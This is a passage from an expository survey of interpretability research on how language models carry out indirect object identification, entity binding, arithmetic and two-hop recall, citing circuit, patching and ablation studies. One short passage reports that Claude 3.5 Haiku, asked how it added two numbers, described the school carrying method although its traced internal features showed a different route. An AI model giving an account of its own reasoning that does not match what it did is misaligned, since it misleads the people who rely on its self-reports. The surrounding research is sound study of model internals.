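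The contrast in GPT-2 was sharpest at head 9 of layer 9, one of the original name movers. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes the same feature at "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly" because the features match. This is close to what the 2024 work on sparse autoencoders suggested about "and". The circuit therefore marks the right name as well as steering attention away from the wrong one. When the right name comes first in the pair, the signals are instead vaguer cues about sentences with a parallel structure.

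The clusters are better evidence than these descriptions, which a language model wrote. Only 63% of the GPT-2 signals passed a test of whether their description identified them better than chance. ACC++ also doesn't trace what causes the MLPs' outputs.

Franco and colleagues found that the signals reaching head 9 of layer 9 point in roughly opposite directions for the two name orders. The same procedure could produce this difference if GPT-2 has a single variable for whether the repeated name was the first or second of the pair, stored as a position along one axis. The two orders would then put the variable at opposite ends of that axis. This wouldn't explain the different features in the two cases, but it does mean that two clusters of circuits needn't be two algorithms.

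### A small core shared by six models

The strongest evidence for a common procedure comes from *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026). Schiffman ignored heads and looked for a core, a small set of directions in a model's activations on which the task depends. The method picks out directions along which activations vary a lot between prompts and strongly influence the answer. A core is sufficient if the model still does the task when only those directions remain, and necessary if removing them reduces performance to near chance.

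Schiffman tested six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A core at the last token alone was sufficient but not necessary, since the models mostly still gave the right name without it. He then extracted cores at two places, the second mention of the repeated name and the last token. The smallest pair that was both sufficient and necessary had between 16 and 143 dimensions in total, depending on the model, which is under 5% of the width of the model's activations.

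The tests used sentence frames and names that played no part in finding the cores. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the model always gives the opposite answer, the results were:

| Intervention | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores | above 0.99 |
| Flip the core at either place | below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| Remove both cores, on the prompts of Wang and colleagues | 0.52 to 0.71 |

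A linear map captures most of the connection between the two cores. Schiffman fitted the map on ordinary runs of the model, from the core at the repeated name to the core at the last token. When he replaced the first core with the one from a prompt with the other answer, the map predicted 61–87% of the resulting change in the second. A map taken from a different model still explained 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for the model's own map.

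Schiffman averaged the difference, at the repeated name, between pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats. The averaging should largely cancel out the particular names and leave something like "first name repeated" versus "second name repeated". The resulting axis was enough to read off the answer but not to change it reliably. Adding the difference between the two names as well reversed the answer in all six models. The axis and the name difference look a lot like the position and token signals that Wang and colleagues found in 2022, though Schiffman used another method and much larger models.

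Schiffman and Franco disagree less than their titles suggest. A core shows where the information passes but not which components put it there, so several mechanisms could write to the same directions. Two circuits can share few signals and still deliver the same result to the last token. Schiffman's six models didn't include Pythia, whose circuits varied with wording. More than one procedure could easily fit in 143 dimensions. There is also a known risk that interventions on a subspace create effects that the model doesn't normally use.

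### A shortcut or an incomplete description?

GPT-2 uses the repetition of a name to choose its answer, rather than simply outputting the second name in the sentence. It answers correctly with the names in either order, and flipping the core at the repeated name reverses its answer. An extra mention of "Mary" also lowers its confidence in that answer, which would be odd if it didn't check which name repeats.

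The first account is incomplete, and its middle step is too general. The model finds the repetition and copies a name at the end, much as Wang and colleagues said. In between, it seems to work out mainly which position in a pair of names to avoid or attend to, and only partly which name. If both names repeat, the heads receive competing signals and the result is a matter of degree, whereas the three-step algorithm would rule out both names and have none left to copy. Wang and colleagues reported much of this, including the position signal and the failures with two repeated names, but the three-step summary leaves it out.

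It is still unclear whether the middle step counts as an algorithm. If GPT-2 uses the same variable for position in the pair in both name orders, it has a fairly general procedure for sentences that introduce two people with "and". If it uses different cues for each order, the step is closer to a small collection of heuristics that feed the same copying heads. Tracing GPT-2 on sentences that introduce the two people separately, without "and", would help to decide, because a mechanism built on second items in a pair should work poorly on them, while the original algorithm should still work.

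## Do models match objects to their owners or places by one mechanism or several?

Given the prompt "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C ...", a language model should continue with "key". The contents of box D aren't in the model's training data, so the model has to connect "key" with "D" as it processes the text and use that connection to complete the prompt. Researchers call this entity binding. It comes up whenever a text mentions several things of the same kind, such as three people who each live in a different city.

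A model could identify box D as part of the first pair and output that pair's object. It could also retrieve the object stored with "D". Both methods give "key" here and agree on every ordinary prompt, so only an intervention can tell them apart.

### Marking pairs by their order

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same internal mark, a "binding ID", and answers questions by matching marks. Their main test used Meta's LLaMA-30b and short contexts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. If the mark is a vector added to each word's representation, then subtracting the first country's representation from the second's and averaging over many contexts should cancel out the specific countries and leave the difference between their marks.

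Feng and Steinhardt used this difference to swap the marks of the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Since there were only two possible answers, this means the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's marks as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

The mark seems to depend on which pair came first when the model built its representations. It isn't the word's location in the text, since answers barely changed when Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information that attention uses so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a small set of directions that mainly encode the order of the pairs, and editing activations along them made models bind an entity to a different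 attribute.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B on prompts with seven boxes. To find out what information the heads carry, they patched activations between prompts that share no objects or box labels. For example, in one prompt a book, a cup and a computer are in boxes A, B and C, and the question is about box C. In the other, a document, a pot and a cross are in boxes X, Y and Z, and the question is about box X. If the patched heads carry "third pair" from the first prompt, the model should answer "cross" on the second. About 70% of the heads in two of the circuit's four groups carried position, and a third group retrieved the object.

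The circuit and the full model both answered 66% of prompts correctly (chance is 14%), so the circuit's faithfulness was 1.00. But equal accuracy doesn't show that they got the same prompts right.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an early exception to the account. On a multiple-choice task, a model bound each letter directly to its option, without an abstract mark.

### Three signals that normally agree

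Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to as many as 20 groups of two or three items and compared three mechanisms:

- Positional: the model stores the place in the list of the pair in question, and retrieves the answer from that place.
- Lexical: the model stores the word in the question, and retrieves the answer that carries a copy of that word.
- Reflexive: the model stores a pointer that leads straight to the answer.

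The reflexive mechanism handles questions that lexical retrieval can't, because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "The key is in box D", the model processes "key" before it reaches "D", so "key" can't carry a copy of "D" and lexical retrieval can't complete "Box D contains the". But "D" can store a pointer to "key". The "D" in the question picks up this pointer from the earlier "D" and passes it to the end of the prompt. Lexical retrieval does work for the opposite question, "Which box is the key in?", because the answer, "D", comes after "key" and can carry a copy of it.

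Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested these routes on the boxes task by blocking attention. When the question named the box, blocking its attention to the earlier mention of that box and the token after it cut accuracy to 6%. When the question named the object, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked its attention to all the earlier objects and boxes.

To measure the three signals separately, they patched between prompts on which each signal leads to a different answer. One of their examples uses these lists:

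- Original: bottle in C, pen in A, ball in Q, rock in N. Which box is the rock in?
- Counterfactual: bottle in Q, ball in A, pen in C, rock in N. Which box is the pen in?

The researchers run the counterfactual prompt, take the residual stream at the last token just before the model retrieves its answer, and copy it into the original run.

| What the copied vector contributes | Its value here | Answer on the original prompt |
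|---|---|---|
| Place in the list | third | Q |
| Word in the question | "pen" | A |
| Pointer to the answer | box C | C |
| Nothing relevant | none | N |

An answer of "C" is ambiguous, because the copied vector might already contain the answer itself and not a pointer to it. So Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used counterfactual prompts whose answer was missing from the original list. The model didn't give that answer, as we would expect if the vector held a pointer, because the list didn't contain the pointer's target. When they copied the vector one layer later, after the answer had been retrieved, the model did give it.

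### Position blurs in the middle of a list

When Google's Gemma 2 2B was given a list of 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of outcomes in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle matched none of the three mechanisms exactly but were close to the position the signal indicated. If the copied position was 10, for instance, the model might retrieve from group 9 or 11.

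The lexical and reflexive signals are sharper because each raises the score of one particular answer. The reflexive signal is the stronger of the two when the answer comes first in its group, and the lexical signal is stronger when the answer comes last.

The blur seems to come from how the model represents order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a group's position in the list from the model's activations. The first and last groups were easy to distinguish, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap increased as the list grew. Padding shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-group list changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups matters more than the amount of text.

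*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test on Gemma 2 2B and also found that position worked well at the edges and poorly in the middle. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) offers a geometric explanation, in which the model's internal address for each fact represents its place in the order of mention, and the addresses are closer together in the middle.

The overall pattern held in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of them on ten tasks.

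### How well the combined model predicts the outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the signals in a causal model, a small hypothetical procedure whose intermediate variables researchers can change in parallel with the network's activations. It gives each answer i in the list the score

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the places the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on p whose width σ depends on p, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If the signals point to places 6, 10 and 14, the formula gives a hump around 6 and spikes at 10 and 14. For a list of 20, the formula needs 44 fitted numbers.

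They ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, averaged the resulting probabilities, and fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations. The next table compares versions of the formula with Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, genres and instruments. A similarity of 1 means two probability distributions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

| Version | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer last |
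|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every answer | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

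The "95% agreement" in the paper's abstract is this similarity score, not the share of answers that the formula gets right. Exact position does worse than treating all answers as equally likely, but it is a weak version of the older account, because it puts all the probability on one place and scores nothing for near misses. Blurring the position alone raises the average from 0.44 to about 0.76. Reaching 0.95 requires both the blur and the other signals.

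These scores also come from runs in which the researchers made the three signals disagree. On an ordinary prompt all three point to the same answer, so the older account's poor score doesn't mean it predicts ordinary answers badly. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with one of the others, Gemma consistently gave the answer those two signals pointed to.

A good fit to results averaged across prompts also can't show whether the three signals compete on every prompt, or whether position decides the answer on some prompts and the word or pointer decides it on others.

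### Longer text and other architectures

To make the prompts more natural, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the pairs, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The mixture of mechanisms barely changed at first. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse, until the first half of the list had almost no usable positional signal except at the first pair. They suggest this may help explain why models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

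Choosing randomly among 12 wordings for each pair made no real difference. But the filler sentences deliberately contained nothing the model would need to bind, so these tests are much easier than an ordinary story in which people and objects keep appearing.

The mix depends on the model's architecture. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the patching test on 22 models and 29 tasks. Of the three mechanisms, the positional one had the largest share in all 13 models that encode token positions the same way in every layer. The lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share in all nine models that vary the encoding between layers. The positional share ranged from 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 65% in Qwen2.5 72B.

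These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained with the same settings. In the standard model, every layer attends to the whole text and encodes positions. In the hybrid, half of the layers see only a window of 128 tokens, and only those layers encode positions. On the boxes task, the hybrid had a lower positional share than the standard model (10.0% against 17.6%) and a higher lexical share (68.6% against 56.6%). The short windows alone don't explain the difference, because a model that had them but encoded positions in every layer had a positional share of 19.4%. The hybrid was much better than the standard model at retrieving several values at once (80.8% against 35.0%). It was worse at picking one key from four similar ones (57.4% against 84.6% when the keys had two of their four words in common).

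Training data also affects which mechanism a model uses. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer on text describing up to eight coloured shapes. It learned to bind almost entirely by position, and its accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 37.2% on lists longer than any in training. Further training that included images, where order doesn't help, shifted it towards matching content and raised that average to 69.5%. The change of mechanism probably doesn't fully explain such gains, because adding filler tokens to the text-only training raised accuracy to 57.5% while the model still relied mostly on position.

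The shares also vary between tasks and prompts. Buzeta and colleagues measured more content matching than positional retrieval in Qwen3, whereas Enouen and Galhotra found position to be the largest share in every Qwen3 model they tested. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, since Enouen and Galhotra pooled 29 tasks and note that models rely heavily on lexical retrieval in the boxes task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found diffuse positional effects in prompts where objects are removed from boxes, but much weaker effects, if any, when the prompt began with two worked examples.

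### One algorithm or three?

The positional account was roughly right for the short lists that provided its best evidence, because position works well at both ends of a list and a list of two pairs has no middle. The account failed when researchers extended it to long lists, where position works less well in the middle. For the same reason, a circuit traced on questions about the first pair may miss components that matter for pairs further into the list.

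The mixture doesn't fit the definition of a single algorithm, because the model doesn't handle every input in the same way. How much it relies on each signal depends on where the pair is in the list and which member of the pair the question asks for. But "collection of heuristics" doesn't describe the mixture well either, because the three mechanisms work with any names and objects that the researchers put into the lists, and each uses an intermediate variable (a place, a word or a pointer). GPT-2's year neurons, by contrast, respond to particular ranges of years. The mechanism closest to a heuristic is the use of position in the middle of a long list, where it narrows the answer down to a few neighbouring pairs.

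There is a good reason for models to have at least one mechanism besides lexical retrieval, which *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls perhaps the most intuitive, "correct" mechanism. A model with only lexical retrieval couldn't identify what box D contains after reading "The key is in box D".

One could also describe the mixture as a single procedure in which the model gives each pair several tags and retrieves the pair that matches best overall. The formula is compatible with this description because it adds the signals, but the real signals are less independent than a sum implies. When the lexical and positional signals point to nearby pairs, the lexical signal gets stronger and the positional one gets weaker. Whether to count one algorithm or three depends partly on what conditions a network must meet to implement a given causal model.

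Either way, we would expect a model that can use neither the word nor the pointer to make mistakes near the right place. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw this when they copied in a word or pointer that referred to nothing in the list. The model then relied on position, and its answers were spread around the place that position indicated.

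## Do models add numbers by rules of thumb or by a procedure?

Three studies of arithmetic in ordinary language models describe the mechanism differently, one as a bag of heuristics, one as a rotation, and one as a rough estimate combined with a memorised table of digits. They differ even though arithmetic seems an easier case than entity binding, because there is little doubt about what an algorithm for it would be. Children learn one at school, and the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition learned another.

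### How the two numbers reach the last token

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and one of the four basic operations. Each number is a single token, so the models never receive its digits separately. None of the models had extra training on arithmetic, and the researchers traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. Most of the detail below concerns Llama3-8B, but the main experiments gave similar results on the other three.

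Activation patching on Llama3-8B showed that one attention head copies the first number to the last token ("="), a second copies the operator, and a third copies the second number. Stopping earlier tokens from influencing what these heads copy did not make the circuit work any worse, so each head carries information about only one token. The MLPs in the second half of the model then do the calculation at "=". A simple classifier could predict the right answer from the activations only at that token, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

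The circuit contains all the MLPs, plus 6 attention heads for addition, subtraction or division and 20 for multiplication. Its average faithfulness is 0.96. Faithfulness measures how close the right answer's logit is to the highest logit of any token, so it is 1 on any prompt the circuit answers correctly. The circuit therefore gets some prompts wrong, but the right answer's logit is still close to the highest on average.

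### Neurons that act as rules

About 200 neurons in each of the later MLPs, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons per operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each one fires for every pair of numbers, and looked at which number tokens it raises. They sorted the patterns into five types of rule:

- Range: the neuron fires when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain interval.
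- Remainder: it fires when a number leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 on division by 5.
- Digit pattern: it fires when a number has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Equal numbers: it fires when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons raise the score of "0".
- Several answers: in division only, it raises a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

To test whether a neuron follows a rule, the researchers compared all the prompts that the rule covers with the same number of prompts that activate the neuron most. For rules that promote an answer directly, they also considered how much the neuron promotes the correct answer. If the two sets of prompts overlapped by at least 60%, they counted the neuron as an example of that rule. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one rule.

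The labels are approximate. One neuron in the last layer matches three rules for addition: answers from 240 to 270, answers from 250 to 300, and answers with a 5 in the tens place. The ten numbers it raises most are 250 to 259, so "answers in the 250s" would describe it better than any of its labels. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rules by what people can recognise. The 91% is good evidence that most of the neurons have regular patterns, but weaker evidence that the five types are the right way to classify them.

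### How small pushes add up to 158

Several neurons can jointly produce the answer to "226 − 68 =". The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but it also raises the scores of 156 and 168. Other neurons have to distinguish 158 from the other two.

The next table is a made-up example that uses the kinds of rules Nikankin and colleagues found. Each rule adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits it.

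| Rule that fires | 158 | 156 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The right answer wins because it is the only one that fits every rule. If the last-digit rule did not fire, 158 and 156 would tie at 3. A real model has many more rules with overlapping effects, so losing one usually matters less.

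The example assumes that the right rules fire. A neuron can respond to answers between 150 and 180 only if its input already distinguishes 226 − 68 from 226 − 168, so part of the subtraction must happen before the neuron activates. Neurons in the first MLP provide some of the information needed, because they respond to properties of single numbers, such as being above 100 or ending in 8. Some later neurons also respond to just one of the two numbers and seem to pass information on to others. A list of rules shows less clearly how the model combines the two numbers.

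### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation tests. In the first, they zeroed all the neurons for one rule at a time. They then compared accuracy on 100 prompts the rule covers and 100 it doesn't, all of which the model had answered correctly. For most rules, accuracy fell more on the covered prompts. The average drop was 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%. Any unrelated damage from zeroing should affect both sets of prompts, so the comparison is fairly convincing.

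In the second test, the researchers identified the rules that should apply to each prompt and ablated the neurons that best fit those rules. Accuracy fell much more than when they ablated the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. This confirms that the labels identify neurons that matter for a particular sum. It doesn't show that the rules are independent of each other, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove. A model that first computed 158 exactly would also need neurons that make it more likely to output 158, so removing them would lower its accuracy too.

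The analysis of failures was less conclusive. Llama3-8B answered 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications correctly. In a comparison of 50 prompts it answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, so the errors don't seem to come from a lack of matching rules. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the incorrect prompts. The comparison leaves out how strongly the same neurons promote wrong answers, which matters just as much in the made-up example.

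Nikankin and colleagues tracked how the rules formed in Pythia-6.9B using its public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They started at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint that did well at arithmetic. The final model's neurons took on their rules gradually. On average across checkpoints, 79% of the rule-following neurons' contribution came from neurons that already followed their final rule. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, so there is no sign of the switch between mechanisms seen in grokking. The model could still have used a different mechanism before step 23,000.

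### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how models represent numbers. They tested three models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Nikankin and colleagues had measured only 23% for GPT-J on addition, but they used numbers up to 300 and didn't instruct it to output a number, so the two studies tested GPT-J on problems of quite different difficulty.

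In GPT-J's early activations, one direction increases steadily with the number, while others repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people count in base 10, and fitted the formula

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The square brackets contain nine values that depend only on the number a, and the matrix C converts them into an activation vector. A circle combined with a straight line traces a helix, and here four circles share one line.

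Adding two numbers then amounts to rotating. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, the model starts with 36 at six tenths of the way round and rotates by nine tenths for 59. The total is one and a half turns, which ends at five tenths, where every number ending in 5 lies. On the circle with period 100, the two numbers add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. The modular addition network uses the same idea, which researchers call the Clock algorithm.

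To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. The table shows results for GPT-J at its best layer, comparing the helix with the real activation and with nine principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

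| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activation (7.21 out of 8.34). It also worked for numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Removing the helix directions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation at that layer. So the helix describes well what GPT-J uses to add and subtract. On three of the other tasks, it did worse than the principal components, and Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models probably use additional structure to represent numbers.

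### What the rotation account leaves open

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the rest of the process in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. MLPs 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
3. MLPs 19 to 27, with a few heads, convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The evidence for a variable that represents the sum is strong. At some layers, the nine-value helix for a + b restored the right answer better than 27 principal components did. The neurons also fit this account. GPT-J still answered 80% of prompts correctly with all but about 1% of its neurons ablated, and the inputs to the remaining neurons rise and fall with periods of about 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing those inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of the performance.

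The evidence is weakest for the second step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the MLPs apply the same trigonometric identities as the modular addition network, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. This gap is substantial because a model that found the sum another way might still represent it on the helix it uses for all numbers. Finding a helix for a + b is therefore much stronger evidence that the model computes the sum as an intermediate variable than that it does so by rotation.

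The helix for the sum also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark thought Llama probably uses modified or additional algorithms. They pointed out that Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in Llama3-8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

GPT-J's mistakes could come from either a procedure or rules of thumb. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The low answers were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, so failing to carry a 1 probably doesn't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the mistakes to the model's final scores for possible answers, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one also score highly. A bag of heuristics could make the same mistakes if its last-digit rules were more reliable than its range rules.

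### A rough estimate and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced its MLPs with a transcoder that has 30 million features across all layers, and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others on a particular prompt. For "36+59=" the graph has two paths:

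- The approximate path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92 is 95. The method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because the correct sum is then the closest number with the right last digit. If the estimate is off by more than 5, the answer will be wrong by a multiple of 10. These errors resemble GPT-J's, though there is no direct evidence that GPT-J has the same two paths.

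Neither path includes a step for carrying the 1, since the rough estimate already accounts for it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carry. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so the description didn't match the mechanism.

The last-digit path relies on a stored table, but each entry covers far more than one sum. The entry for 6 and 9 serves 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and every other pair with those endings. It also works in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in three quite different contexts:

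- In a table of astronomical observations, one starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so this one should end at about minute 45.
- In a table of monthly business costs, the latest figures rise by about $9,000 each time, and the one after $26,880 is $35,820.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to give the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995.

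In the citation example, the researchers replaced the feature for adding last digits 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last digit comes from 9 + 9 = 18. This is good evidence that the feature performs a step of addition and doesn't just respond to the format of a sum.

Claude can also use the result of an addition as a step in a longer calculation. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9", but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the 9 contributes to the right answer, 27.

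Lindsey and colleagues caution that the graphs describe the replacement model, an imperfect copy of Claude, and that they gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The swap in the citation is more reliable evidence because the researchers made it in Claude itself.

### Rules and waves can describe the same neuron

The heuristics account and the helix account are more compatible than they first appear. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10). The input is 1 when the sum ends in 5, about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower otherwise. If the neuron fires only when its input is above 0.9, it fires for exactly the sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this behavior a digit-pattern rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a wave with a period of 10.

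Range rules can arise in a similar way. A wave with a period of 100 that peaks at 65 is above 0.58 for sums from 50 to 80 and from 150 to 180. The straight-line part of the helix, which increases with the number, could then separate the two ranges. The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to combine the same components, with slow waves or the line giving the rough size and the wave with a period of 10 giving the last digit. Some patterns are harder to build from four waves and a line, such as a neuron that fires only when the two numbers are equal, because it responds to neither number alone nor to their sum.

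Researchers still disagree about whether the rules work separately or depend on a shared variable. If the neurons all read one representation of the sum, changing that representation should change their contributions together and produce the answer to a different addition problem. If each rule works separately from the original numbers, changing the representation should have little effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching results favour a shared variable in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations fit either possibility, because the same neurons would matter in both cases.

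Later work on Llama also supports a shared variable. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that the model has a small set of addition neurons that can be grouped by period, which directly connects the neuron account to the helix account. The study fitted the waves on ordinary addition at layer 18, then altered them to represent a different sum. This also steered Llama's answers on other tasks, such as problems about cyclic concepts, for which it seems to use the same addition module. This result would be hard to explain if each neuron followed its own rule with no shared representation.

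There may be no single answer for all models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that how they split numbers into tokens determines whether periodic representations appear. If an answer takes several tokens, the model must solve a modular addition problem for each one, which produces circular representations. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which representation develops depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both used only prompts with single-token answers. Differences between GPT-J and Llama are therefore unsurprising, although language models learn from much more than sums.

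For addition, "bag of heuristics" is probably a fair description of how the late neurons turn a sum into an answer, but it is misleading if it suggests that those neurons don't depend on a common variable. "Clock algorithm" describes the representation well, but no one has fully shown that the model computes the sum that way. The alternative to the heuristics account has less support for multiplication and division, where the helix did worse than the principal components. Whether rules that together determine the answer count as an algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined.

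### Arithmetic depends on rarely used weights

Another approach is to test whether arithmetic uses the same weights as memorised text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and its curvature measures how sharply that error rises when the weights change in a particular direction.

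A memorised passage has high curvature in a few weight directions, because small changes along them spoil the model's recall of it. These directions differ between passages, so averaging over a lot of text makes each one look nearly flat. Directions that many inputs share keep a high curvature in the average. Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens and used it to divide the MLP weights in layers 23 to 25 into components. They kept the components with the highest curvature, which made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

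The edited model could no longer recite most of the text that it had memorised. The effect on other tasks varied:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

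The damage was fairly specific to arithmetic. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, until the final sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. On a harder multiple-choice test, its score in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score in computer science stayed at about 26%.

Low average curvature may only mean that the model seldom uses those weights, so the results don't establish that it memorises arithmetic and reasons about logic. The tests of factual recall suggest that frequency of use matters. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original. The model has to retrieve both from memory, so the edit seems to separate rare from common at least as much as it separates lookup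 from computation.

A clock for adding numbers would also be unused on most text, and that alone could make its weights look flat on average. Merullo and colleagues similarly point out that the directions they removed could contain a precise structure like the helix or a set of narrow rules. One could test this by checking whether the edited model still forms a helix for the sum and, if it does, whether the late neurons can still turn it into the right answer.

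## Does a correct answer to a two-step question show that both steps were taken?

A two-step factual question asks about something it describes but doesn't name. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", one can work out that the performer is John Lennon and then recall that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call each step a hop and the unnamed middle term (Lennon) the bridge entity. The bridge is an intermediate variable, like the sum in "(4 + 5) * 3". But a model could also get the answer without identifying Lennon, because the song and Yoko Ono appear together in a lot of text.

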